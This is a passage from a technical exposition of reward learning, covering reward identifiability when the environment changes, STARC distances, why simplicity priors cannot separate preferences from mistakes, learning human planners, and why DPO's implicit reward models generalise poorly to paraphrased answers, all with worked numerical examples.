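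| Return at γ = 0.95 | 1 | 3.8 | −1.2 |

A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 takes the detour under the first reward and the direct route under the second. With a larger potential, a smaller change in γ would produce the same reversal.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given environment and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

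### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The theorem treats every wrong result alike, whereas a designer would also like to know how wrong a learned reward can be. The obvious measure is the straight-line distance between two rewards written as lists of numbers. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show that this measure can be large for rewards that agree about every policy and tiny for rewards that disagree about everything. They propose a family of distances, named after "standardised reward comparison", which involve three steps. In the version that Skalse and Abate use, these are:

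1. Replace each reward by the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, where size is the square root of the sum of squares.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. It is easy to calculate for an agent that faces the same choice between three actions at every step. With only one state, potential shaping just adds a constant to every action's reward, so the first step is to subtract the average. The rewards (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) become (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Dividing each by its length, √2, leaves them 1 apart, and the distance is half of that, 0.5.

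| First reward | Second reward | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | (30, 20, 10) | 33.7 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) | 0.03 | 1 |

The STARC distance is useful because it bounds regret, which here means the true reward an agent may lose by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as its old one. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some pair of policies, it is also at least a smaller constant times that distance. The constants depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. An earlier distance called EPIC, which ignores how the environment works, provides neither bound for regret in this sense. The tradeoff is that a STARC distance holds for only one environment. For example,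 Ana's and Ben's rewards are at distance 0 in the dry season but not in the rainy one.

With a distance, the argument about tied rewards gives a number. Let d be the largest distance, measured in the new environment, between two rewards that are tied on data from the old one. Call these rewards R₁ and R₂, and let O be whatever the rule returns. Going from R₁ to R₂ by way of O cannot be shorter than going directly, so

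distance(R₁, O) + distance(O, R₂) ≥ d

and at least one of the two terms is d/2 or more. Every choice rule therefore errs by at least d/2 for some true reward. The same argument works for any measure of distance, and some rules achieve the bound, as the midpoint did in Lazzati and Metelli's driving example.

For a change of environment, d is usually as bad as it can be. Skalse and Abate prove that d = 1 if the new environment changes the effects of even one action in one state. The same holds if the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's actions have some influence on where it goes. They illustrate the first result with a robot on a slippery floor made of square cells. If the robot tries to move right, it goes right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability ⅓. The other directions work the same way. Two rewards like these are then tied:

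| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally, to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally, to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry floor the robot never moves diagonally, and the second reward is exactly the opposite of the first.

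When d = 1, even a safe compromise is of little use. After the first two steps of the calculation, two rewards at distance 1 are opposite points on a sphere. The only point 0.5 from both is the centre, which represents the reward that assigns all policies equal value. Any reward that ranks some policies above others is at least 0.71 from one of the two.

### How far the result depends on extreme rewards

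It may seem odd that a tiny change in the environment could do so much damage. Suppose the chance of a dry arrival falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. To find a courier who behaves like Ana before the change but prefers the corridor afterwards, we need rewards x for a dry arrival and y for a wet one such that

0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.49x + 0.51y = 0.4

The solution is x = 31 and y = −29. A solution exists whatever number is on the right of the second equation, because two different sets of probabilities that each add up to 1 cannot be multiples of each other. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to prove that if the effects of every action change in every state, then for any policy, some reward tied with the true one makes that policy optimal.

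Few couriers would value a dry parcel at 31 and a wet one at −29 when choosing the courtyard over the corridor is worth only 0.5 to them. If the designer knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 2, the rewards for the two arrivals differ by at most 2. Changing the chance of a dry arrival by one percentage point then changes the courtyard's average reward by at most 0.02, so every tied reward within these limits favours the courtyard as long as that chance stays between 25 and 75 per cent. The tie is therefore harmless for a moderate change in the weather, but not in the rainy season, when the chance is 10 per cent.

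### Removing ties with a smaller hypothesis space

Limiting the size of rewards is one way to shrink the hypothesis space. Another is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and the action, not on what happens next. The reward for crossing the courtyard is then a single number, so the space excludes Ben's reward, and no two rewards in it can differ by redistribution alone. This breaks the tie in the example, so the learner returns a reward of 1 for crossing.

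Many designers make this restriction for convenience. Within one environment, replacing a reward that depends on the next state with its average for each state and action leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But the average depends on the probabilities of the next states. For Ben, it is 1 in the dry season and 0.2 in the rainy season, so no single number gives his average reward in both.

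The restriction therefore helps only if the true reward is of the restricted kind. If the robot is learning from Ben, the restricted learner still fits his behaviour perfectly, but when the rain comes, it sends his parcels across the courtyard for an average reward of 0.2, although the corridor would have given him 0.5. Skalse and colleagues say the assumption "may or may not be warranted", and the robot cannot tell from behaviour in the dry season whether it is.

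The restriction also leaves some potential shaping in place. Suppose each trip has a second step, in which the courier unpacks the parcel, and γ is 0.9. The parcel is then dry, wet or late, and it is late if the courier took the corridor. Consider two rewards that depend only on the state and the action:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the courtyard | 1 | 0.1 |
| Using the corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
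| Unpacking a dry parcel, in any way | 0 | 2 |
| Unpacking a wet or late parcel, in any way | 0 | 0 |
| Return from crossing, dry season | 1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Return from crossing, rainy season | 1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.28 |

The two rewards are tied in the dry season and disagree in the rainy one. Ben's preference for dry parcels now appears as a reward for the next step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for maximum-entropy experts, including for continuous states and actions. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities, even unlimited data determine a state-action reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the expert never reaches.

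An even smaller space can also rule out potential shaping. Skalse and Abate's example contains only rewards that are non-zero for a single transition. No two of these rewards differ by potential shaping alone, but few real tasks fit such a narrow space.

### When the right inductive bias helps

Skalse and Abate say of their theorem that "it does not make any difference which inductive bias" the learner uses. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible true reward, so designers should still care how a learner breaks ties. Suppose 90 of every 100 couriers are like Ana and ten are like Ben. In the rainy season, a rule that always returns Ana's reward gives the right route for 90 per cent of couriers, and a rule that always returns Ben's gives it for 10 per cent. Neither rule guarantees the right route for every courier, but any designer would prefer the first.

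Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version, in which the true reward comes from some distribution. Pick a set of likely rewards. The result will be right with probability at least 1 − δ under these conditions:

- The true reward belongs to the set with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The learner returns a member of the set whenever one fits the data.
- Any members of the set that are tied with each other lead to the same result.

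To see why, suppose the true reward is in the set. Then at least one member fits the data, so the learner returns a member that is tied with the true reward. By the last condition, both lead to the same result.

The set could contain all sufficiently simple rewards, or all rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The last condition can fail even when people's rewards are simple and the learner prefers simple rewards. Ana's and Ben's rewards are both simple, Ana's because it treats both arrivals alike and Ben's because only one kind of arrival earns him anything in the courtyard. Which one the learner favours depends on the kind of simplicity it prefers. A preference for small rewards would treat dry and wet arrivals alike, as Ana does, while a preference for few non-zero rewards would favour Ben's.

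The rule that is right most often also may not do best on average. If a share q of couriers are like Ben, crossing in the rainy season is worth 1 − 0.8q on average, compared with 0.5 for the corridor. Crossing is therefore better on average until q reaches 62.5 per cent, although it is the wrong route for most couriers once q passes 50 per cent. These thresholds differ because Ana loses more from the wrong route than Ben does, which a designer who knows only how often a rule is right would miss.

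### Evidence that a bias matches people's rewards

Accuracy on dry-season demonstrations, even ones held back from training, cannot show that a learner's bias suits the people it serves. That requires evidence that distinguishes between the reward functions that fit those demonstrations equally well.

One such source is the same person in a different environment. In the rainy season, Ana still crosses the courtyard on 62 per cent of trips, Ben on only 43 per cent. If the corridor's value is given, the two seasons provide two equations for the two unknown rewards, and the learner no longer needs a bias to choose their values. With three possible outcomes, it would need a third season with suitably different probabilities.

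Asking people to compare outcomes can distinguish Ben from Ana even if the weather never changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Ben would choose a dry arrival over a wet one 88 per cent of the time, and Ana would choose each half the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition that can occur in the environment, provided they cover stretches of behaviour of every length, including a single step compared with doing nothing. The result requires people's errors to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and it does not extend to transitions that become possible only after the environment changes.

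These methods establish what one person wants. To rely on a bias for new people, a designer needs evidence about the population. The designer could train the robot on dry-season behaviour from a random sample of couriers, find out what each of them wants in the rain, and count how often the robot's route is right. If it is right for all of 59 couriers, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it is right for at least 95 per cent of the population, because a rule with a lower success rate would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. The result would apply only to that population and that change in the weather, and would not be evidence about what happens when someone closes the corridor.

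Researchers more often test transfer in simulation. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies two assumptions about rewards that change over time. One is that they are sparse, and the other is that they have low rank, meaning they combine only a few fixed patterns. The simulated agent explores a grid, becomes thirsty and heads for water, then goes home. The learner infers the reward in one grid and plans with it in another that has new barriers and some cells that hold the agent in place with probability 0.8 whatever it does. This is the right way to test whether a method can exploit such an assumption when it is true. But the experimenters wrote the true reward themselves, so success in the second grid would not show that real people's rewards are sparse or have low rank.

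## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

The robot that watched Ana and Ben knew how each of them turned a reward into behaviour, but nobody knows this exactly for real people. People misjudge probabilities, give in to temptation and plan badly. Many of these mistakes are systematic, so the Boltzmann formula, which assumes random errors, doesn't describe them. A learner that has to infer both the reward and the mistakes faces many more ties, where different combinations of the two fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple explanations does not break these ties correctly.

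### Five explanations of one chess move

Suppose Dana moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it, and goes on to lose the game. Most onlookers would say that she wanted to win and overlooked the pawn. This explanation has two parts: a reward R, under which winning is good, and a planner p, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy. The pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π completely, so it knows what Dana would play in every position. At least four other pairs fit just as well:

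| Planner | Reward | Advice from a helper that adopts this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible: looks ahead but overlooks some captures | Winning is good | A better move |
| Perfect: picks the move with the highest reward | 1 for the move Dana plays, 0 for any other | The same losing move |
| Perverse: picks the move with the lowest reward | −1 for the move Dana plays, 0 for any other | Any move except hers |
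| Indifferent: plays Dana's moves whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | No preference between moves |
| Reversed: pursues the opposite of its reward, with Dana's oversights | Losing is good | How to lose |

All five pairs predict the same move in every position, so watching more games cannot distinguish them. Changing the environment could distinguish Ana from Ben, but not these pairs, because a planner can specify a different response for every environment.

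Every possible reward fits Dana's moves, since the indifferent planner produces them from any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the helper has no safe option. Whatever policy it follows, some reward that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### How simple the strange explanations are

The perfect, perverse and indifferent planners look contrived, and a learner might avoid them by preferring simple explanations. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because one line of code can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. A learner can use this measure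 as a prior by halving an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. For the indifferent planner, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs a pair fitting Dana's behaviour, whichever pair that is.
2. Add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward. This gives her policy.
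3. Add an instruction that turns the policy into a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero.

The new program is longer than the shortest one only by the added instructions, which take a small number of bits, c. For the perfect planner, the third step instead assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and attaches a planner that picks the highest reward. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives the perverse pair.

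A contrived pair within c bits of the minimum can still be far less probable than the sensible pair. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the indifferent pair were 20 bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible pair by about a million to one. To show that a learner would choose a contrived pair, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the sensible pair is well above the minimum.

They don't need this for the reversed pair, whose complexity they prove is within c bits of the sensible pair's. A programmer could turn one into the other by replacing "win" with "lose" and "highest" with "lowest", which leaves the length almost unchanged. Simplicity therefore gives a learner hardly any reason to think that Dana wants to win rather than lose, even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all.

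### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum complexity, and they give three reasons for thinking so.

First, a sensible account of a person has to specify the size of every bias, which makes it complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any program that reproduces people's behaviour has to reproduce these effects too, so every pair that fits the behaviour is complex. If Dana chooses her moves by pursuing a goal with a flawed search, describing the goal and the search may be the shortest way to generate her moves.

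The second and stronger reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If sensible observers divide the same behaviour into wants and mistakes differently, the shortest program can match at most one of their divisions, and picking out any other takes extra information.

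The third reason is that philosophers and economists have long searched without success for a simple method of dividing behaviour in this way. This is weak evidence, because a short program can be extremely hard to find, and physicists are still searching for simple laws too.

The conjecture therefore remains open, but a learner that relies on simplicity alone still has the reversed pair to deal with.

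### Changing the measure of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages, such as one where the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair. Switching between two languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. To choose a language that favors the sensible pair, a designer would already have to know the pair, or at least a good deal about it, so the choice would build in the assumption that the learner was supposed to do without.

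Another option is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. In a position with 30 legal moves, the perfect planner has to work out Dana's move 30 times, once to score each option. The indifferent planner works it out only once, so the penalty doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perfect and perverse planners can avoid most of the delay too, if they are allowed to read the reward's program instead of only its output.

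A designer might also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three contrived pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one that uses the indifferent planner in half of all positions and the perfect planner in the rest.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People routinely judge each other's aims, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and stress that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

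The learner could make an assumption about what happens inside the person. In one example, Alice calls a bet in poker instead of folding. She may want the money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. If she called because her cards are strong, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confident play convinced her that he would win, she wants him to win. The act is the same in both cases, so the learner would have to tell them apart by her reasoning, and for that it would need to know what the parts of her reasoning refer to.

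For language models, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, take their assumptions from another language model. It reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own β:

β = σ(k·(t − D))

Here t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so the reward model learns very little from the second. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with this method chose biased answers significantly less often than one trained in the ordinary way.

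The judge sometimes got the direction wrong for a whole type of bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples per type to find these cases, then reversed the judge's verdicts for those types. These few labels were enough to settle the direction, but they had to come from people who already knew which answers were mistakes.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

Suppose a club pays Dana to win some of her games. The learner knows her reward in those games, so it can learn how she plans and then use that to infer what she wants in other games. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated demonstrators.

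The demonstrators moved around random grids in which seven squares carried rewards. One planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or prone to temptation, in one version that foresaw the temptation and one that didn't. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The learner saw 7,000 policies along with their rewards and trained a neural network to turn the rewards into the policies. It then kept the network fixed and, for 1,000 further policies, adjusted a guessed reward until the network's output matched the behaviour. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned perfectly with it and measured how much true reward the plan collected:

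| How the learner got its planner | Share of the possible reward, average |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect | 67.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. This version had no information about what a planner should look like. It was the best at predicting actions, but the rewards it learned were almost worthless. In new grids with the same rewards, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 62.0 per cent for the version that learned from known rewards. Its learned rewards scored exactly 2.6 per cent for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that they hardly depended on which demonstrator it learned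 from. The indifferent planner would give the same pattern.

Learning the planner introduced errors, because the network planned only approximately. For the perfect demonstrator, using an exact planning program instead raised the score from 86.9 to 98.1 per cent. But the same program averaged only 71.9 per cent over all 12 demonstrators, and scored 8.7 per cent on the noisy version of the perfect one. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need a compromise between fixed assumptions and pure learning, at least until planning networks improved.

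Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this drawback by leaving out the planner. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. On the 2019 benchmark, the method did at least as well as the learned planner for every type of demonstrator and came close to the maximum. It can also learn from behaviour that doesn't attempt the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go. A second arm trained on the inferred reward covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

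Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. They prove that with enough data the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that the people it later serves behave like those in the training data. That condition may not hold, since Dana may be more careless when nobody is paying her. And if nobody in the training data loses on purpose, a parent who lets a child win will look like a weak player.

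### How accurate the planner has to be

Skalse and Abate expect every practical behavioural model to be at least slightly wrong, so it is important to know how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one alarming result and one reassuring one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The alarming result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person choosing a number between 0 and 1 prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide and the person is a billion times as likely to choose from it as the model predicts,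 they still do so less than once in a thousand choices. A learner that sees only such a choice concludes that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's error has to fall on exactly the actions the learner observes.

The reassuring result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some reward has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

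expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the assumed and the true behaviour

where the divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c now stands for how strongly the condition holds. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound on the squared error is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the bound is on the square, halving the error it allows takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

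Ordinary tasks can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Their experiments still support the hopeful view. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position, and its error shrank as the researchers changed its model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. This was an easy case because only one number was unknown and the model moved straight towards the truth. The theorems also assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, so they don't cover cases where several rewards fit the data equally well.

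In the grid experiments of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating the expert's β was generally safer than overestimating it, and a learner with little data did best when it assumed a β lower than the true one. At a lower β, a single mistake by the expert misleads the learner less.

If the learner knows what kind of mistake a person makes, the mistake can even be useful. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole no matter which reward is larger, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so the learner can tell which it is.

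### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that the way a person plans doesn't change, but Dana may be getting better at chess. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can infer from someone who is improving.

If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best, but in general nothing about how the other actions compare. The same is true for a person who always acts optimally.

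The observer can learn more from a person who follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β and whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. It can infer the rewards from how often the person has taken each action. If the person's estimates improve fast enough, the bound on the observer's average error falls roughly tenfold between 100 and 10,000 steps. If Dana never learns to notice pawns, this bound does not apply, and the observer may keep treating her oversight as something she wants.

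## One language model, two ways of computing a reward

Two reward models can learn different rewards even if they start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss, and therefore the same assumptions about people. They need only differ in the formula that turns the network's output into a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two such formulas in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* In one of their tests, models with the first formula ranked every reworded answer correctly, while models with the second ranked nearly all of them incorrectly.

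### The two formulas

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into a hidden representation h, a list of numbers that summarises it. The model also stores a list of weights U_v for every token v in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it multiplies each U_v by h to get a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula of the same form as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

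An explicit reward model is the usual kind, which replaces the token lists with a single list of weights, u:

r_explicit(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the representation of the prompt together with the whole response.

An implicit reward model keeps the language model as it is and measures how much likelier training has made a response:

r_implicit(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

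The reference model π_ref is usually the language model as it was before this training, so every response starts with a score of zero. β is a fixed positive number, unrelated to the reliability of a demonstrator. With β = 0.1, a response that training makes 20 times as likely gets a score of 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30, and one that becomes half as likely gets −0.07.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the implicit formula. Before then, engineers usually trained an explicit reward model and then used reinforcement learning to make a language model score well under it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the implicit formula to compute the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting network can both write responses and score them.

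### Both formulas can express the same preferences

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the implicit formula can express every reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Apart from that shift, its hypothesis space is no smaller.

Take any reward r(x, y). Suppose engineers want a policy with a high average reward but subtract a penalty, β times the divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy is

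π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right is an implicit reward, and the second depends only on the prompt. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the second term cancels out of every comparison. Therefore r and the implicit reward predict the same preferences.

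With β = 1 and three possible responses, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | Probability under π_r | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

Every score has fallen by 1.55, so the gaps between them are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that among all rewards that differ only by such shifts, exactly one has the implicit form. The formula therefore removes the ambiguity between scores of 1 and 2 and scores of 101 and 102, though this ambiguity was harmless because the gap is the same in both pairs.

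The theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability and that π can be any distribution, whereas a particular network can produce only some distributions. This limit doesn't seem to have mattered for fitting the data in Razin and colleagues' main experiments, where both kinds of model ended with similar training losses and ranked more than 99 per cent of the training comparisons correctly. Both hypothesis spaces therefore contained rewards that fitted the data, but training produced a different one in each.

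### How one comparison changes the score of another response

To find out why, Razin and colleagues worked out how a single training step changes the reward for a response the model has not seen. They first assumed that the representations h stay fixed, so training changes only u or the token lists U.

Suppose a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻. Gradient descent takes a step of size η, scaled by

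g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺))

which is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and shrinks as the model learns.

For the explicit model, the gap in scores is u · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)), so the step that widens it fastest is

new u = u + ηg · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))

The score of an unseen response ȳ to a prompt x̄ is u times its own representation. It therefore changes by

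ηg · h(x̄, ȳ) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))

The score rises if the representation of ȳ aligns more closely with that of y⁺ than with that of y⁻. The words in ȳ affect the score only through this representation, and language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

The implicit model is easiest to follow when each response is a single token. The log probability of token y is then

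log π(y | x) = U_y · h(x) − log Σ exp(U_v · h(x))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels from the gap between y⁺ and y⁻. The training step adds ηgβ · h(x) to the list for y⁺, subtracts the same amount from the list for y⁻, and leaves every other list alone. The probability of any other token changes only because all the probabilities must still add up to 1, and this multiplies all of them by the same factor.

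For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the reader agrees with a statement, and a person prefers "yes" to "no". The language model starts with probabilities of 0.4 for "yes", 0.4 for "certainly", 0.1 for "no" and 0.1 for "nope". To first order, one step changes the scores as follows:

| Response | Representation | Change, explicit (× ηg) | Change, implicit (× ηgβ² · size of h(x) squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
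| yes | (1, 0) | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| certainly | (0.8, 0.6) | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| nope | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| no | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.3 |

The two columns use different units, so only differences within a column are meaningful. The explicit model now scores "certainly" above "nope". The implicit model has lowered both scores by the same amount, so it has not learned which is better.

In longer responses, each token of the unseen response interacts with each token of the training responses. The change in the implicit score is approximately

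ηgβ² · [ Σ ρ · (similarity of contexts) over the tokens of y⁺ − the same sum over the tokens of y⁻ ]

A token's context is the representation of everything before it, and the similarity is the product of two such representations. For a token a in the unseen response and a token b in the training response,

ρ = (1 if a = b, otherwise 0) − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The overlap is large when the model predicts the same tokens in both places. If a and b are the same token, ρ is positive, and a similar context raises the score just as a similar representation does in the explicit model. If they differ, ρ can be negative. This is most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do.

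Suppose "yes" and "certainly" each have probability 0.5 after the opening words of an answer that agrees. Then ρ for this pair is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, so training on "yes" lowers the score of "certainly". Suppose "no" and "nope" are equally likely after the opening words of an answer that disagrees. Their ρ is also −0.5, but the formula subtracts the sum for the rejected response, so the score of "nope" rises. If the two kinds of opening have dissimilar representations, the remaining terms for these final words are close to zero. Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" therefore makes it score "nope" above "certainly".

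### The one-token theorem and the max-margin separator

Razin and colleagues turned the one-token case into a theorem about complete training runs. It assumes fixed representations, training responses of one token each, a small enough step size, and explicit and implicit models that are both able to rank all the training comparisons correctly. They prove three things:

- Both models fit the training data. Their losses fall towards zero and their training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.
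- On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent throughout training, however good its representations are. The two scores are always equal, and a tie counts as half right.
- After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every unseen pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly.

The max-margin separator is the shortest list of weights u\* that keeps every preferred response ahead by at least 1:

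u\* = the smallest u for which u · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)) ≥ 1 in every training comparison

As with the sorting robot that learned from comparisons, the direction of the trained weights approaches that of u\*. In the "yes" and "no" example, the only training difference is (2, 0), so u\* = (0.5, 0). With these weights, "certainly" scores 0.4 and "nope" scores −0.4, which is the right order.

The guarantee for the explicit model depends on the quality of the representations. Suppose the first number in the representation measures agreement and the second politeness, and the training data contain only a polite "yes" at (1, 1) and a rude "no" at (−1, −1). Then u\* = (0.25, 0.25), which weights agreement and politeness equally. A very rude "yes" at (1, −1.5) scores −0.125 and a very polite "no" at (−1, 1.5) scores 0.125, so the explicit model wrongly ranks the "no" above the "yes". An explicit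 model can generalise to new words, but the training data still don't determine how to weight features that always occurred together.

The theorem also does not cover new prompts with familiar responses. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that implicit models can generalise well in that case.

### Training answers in different words

Razin and colleagues then tested the prediction with the whole network free to change, representations included. Their prompts asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". The agreeing answer was always the preferred one. They trained on 80 prompts and held back 40, then replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean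 toward nope". The table gives average accuracy over four small language models with three training runs each:

| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models handled new prompts perfectly, but their accuracy was only 2 per cent when the answers were reworded. That is far worse than guessing, and it matches the prediction that synonyms of a preferred answer can lose score while synonyms of a rejected one gain it. The result held when Razin and colleagues changed the step size and β. However, the test used only four paraphrased answers, two for each side, and all the training answers followed a few fixed patterns, so implicit models should do better on real data.

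The max-margin separator, which Razin and colleagues computed from the representations before any reward training, also predicted the explicit models' success. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for models already trained to follow instructions and about 97 per cent for the others.

A third kind of reward model prompts the language model with a question, a response and a request to judge whether the response is correct, then uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Like an implicit model, it computes its reward from token probabilities, but it uses the same token for every response, so the response's words affect the reward mainly through the language model's representation of them. These models also ranked the paraphrases perfectly, although they used a different training loss. The problem with implicit models therefore seems to be that they score a response by the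 probability of its own words.

### Six language models on ordinary data

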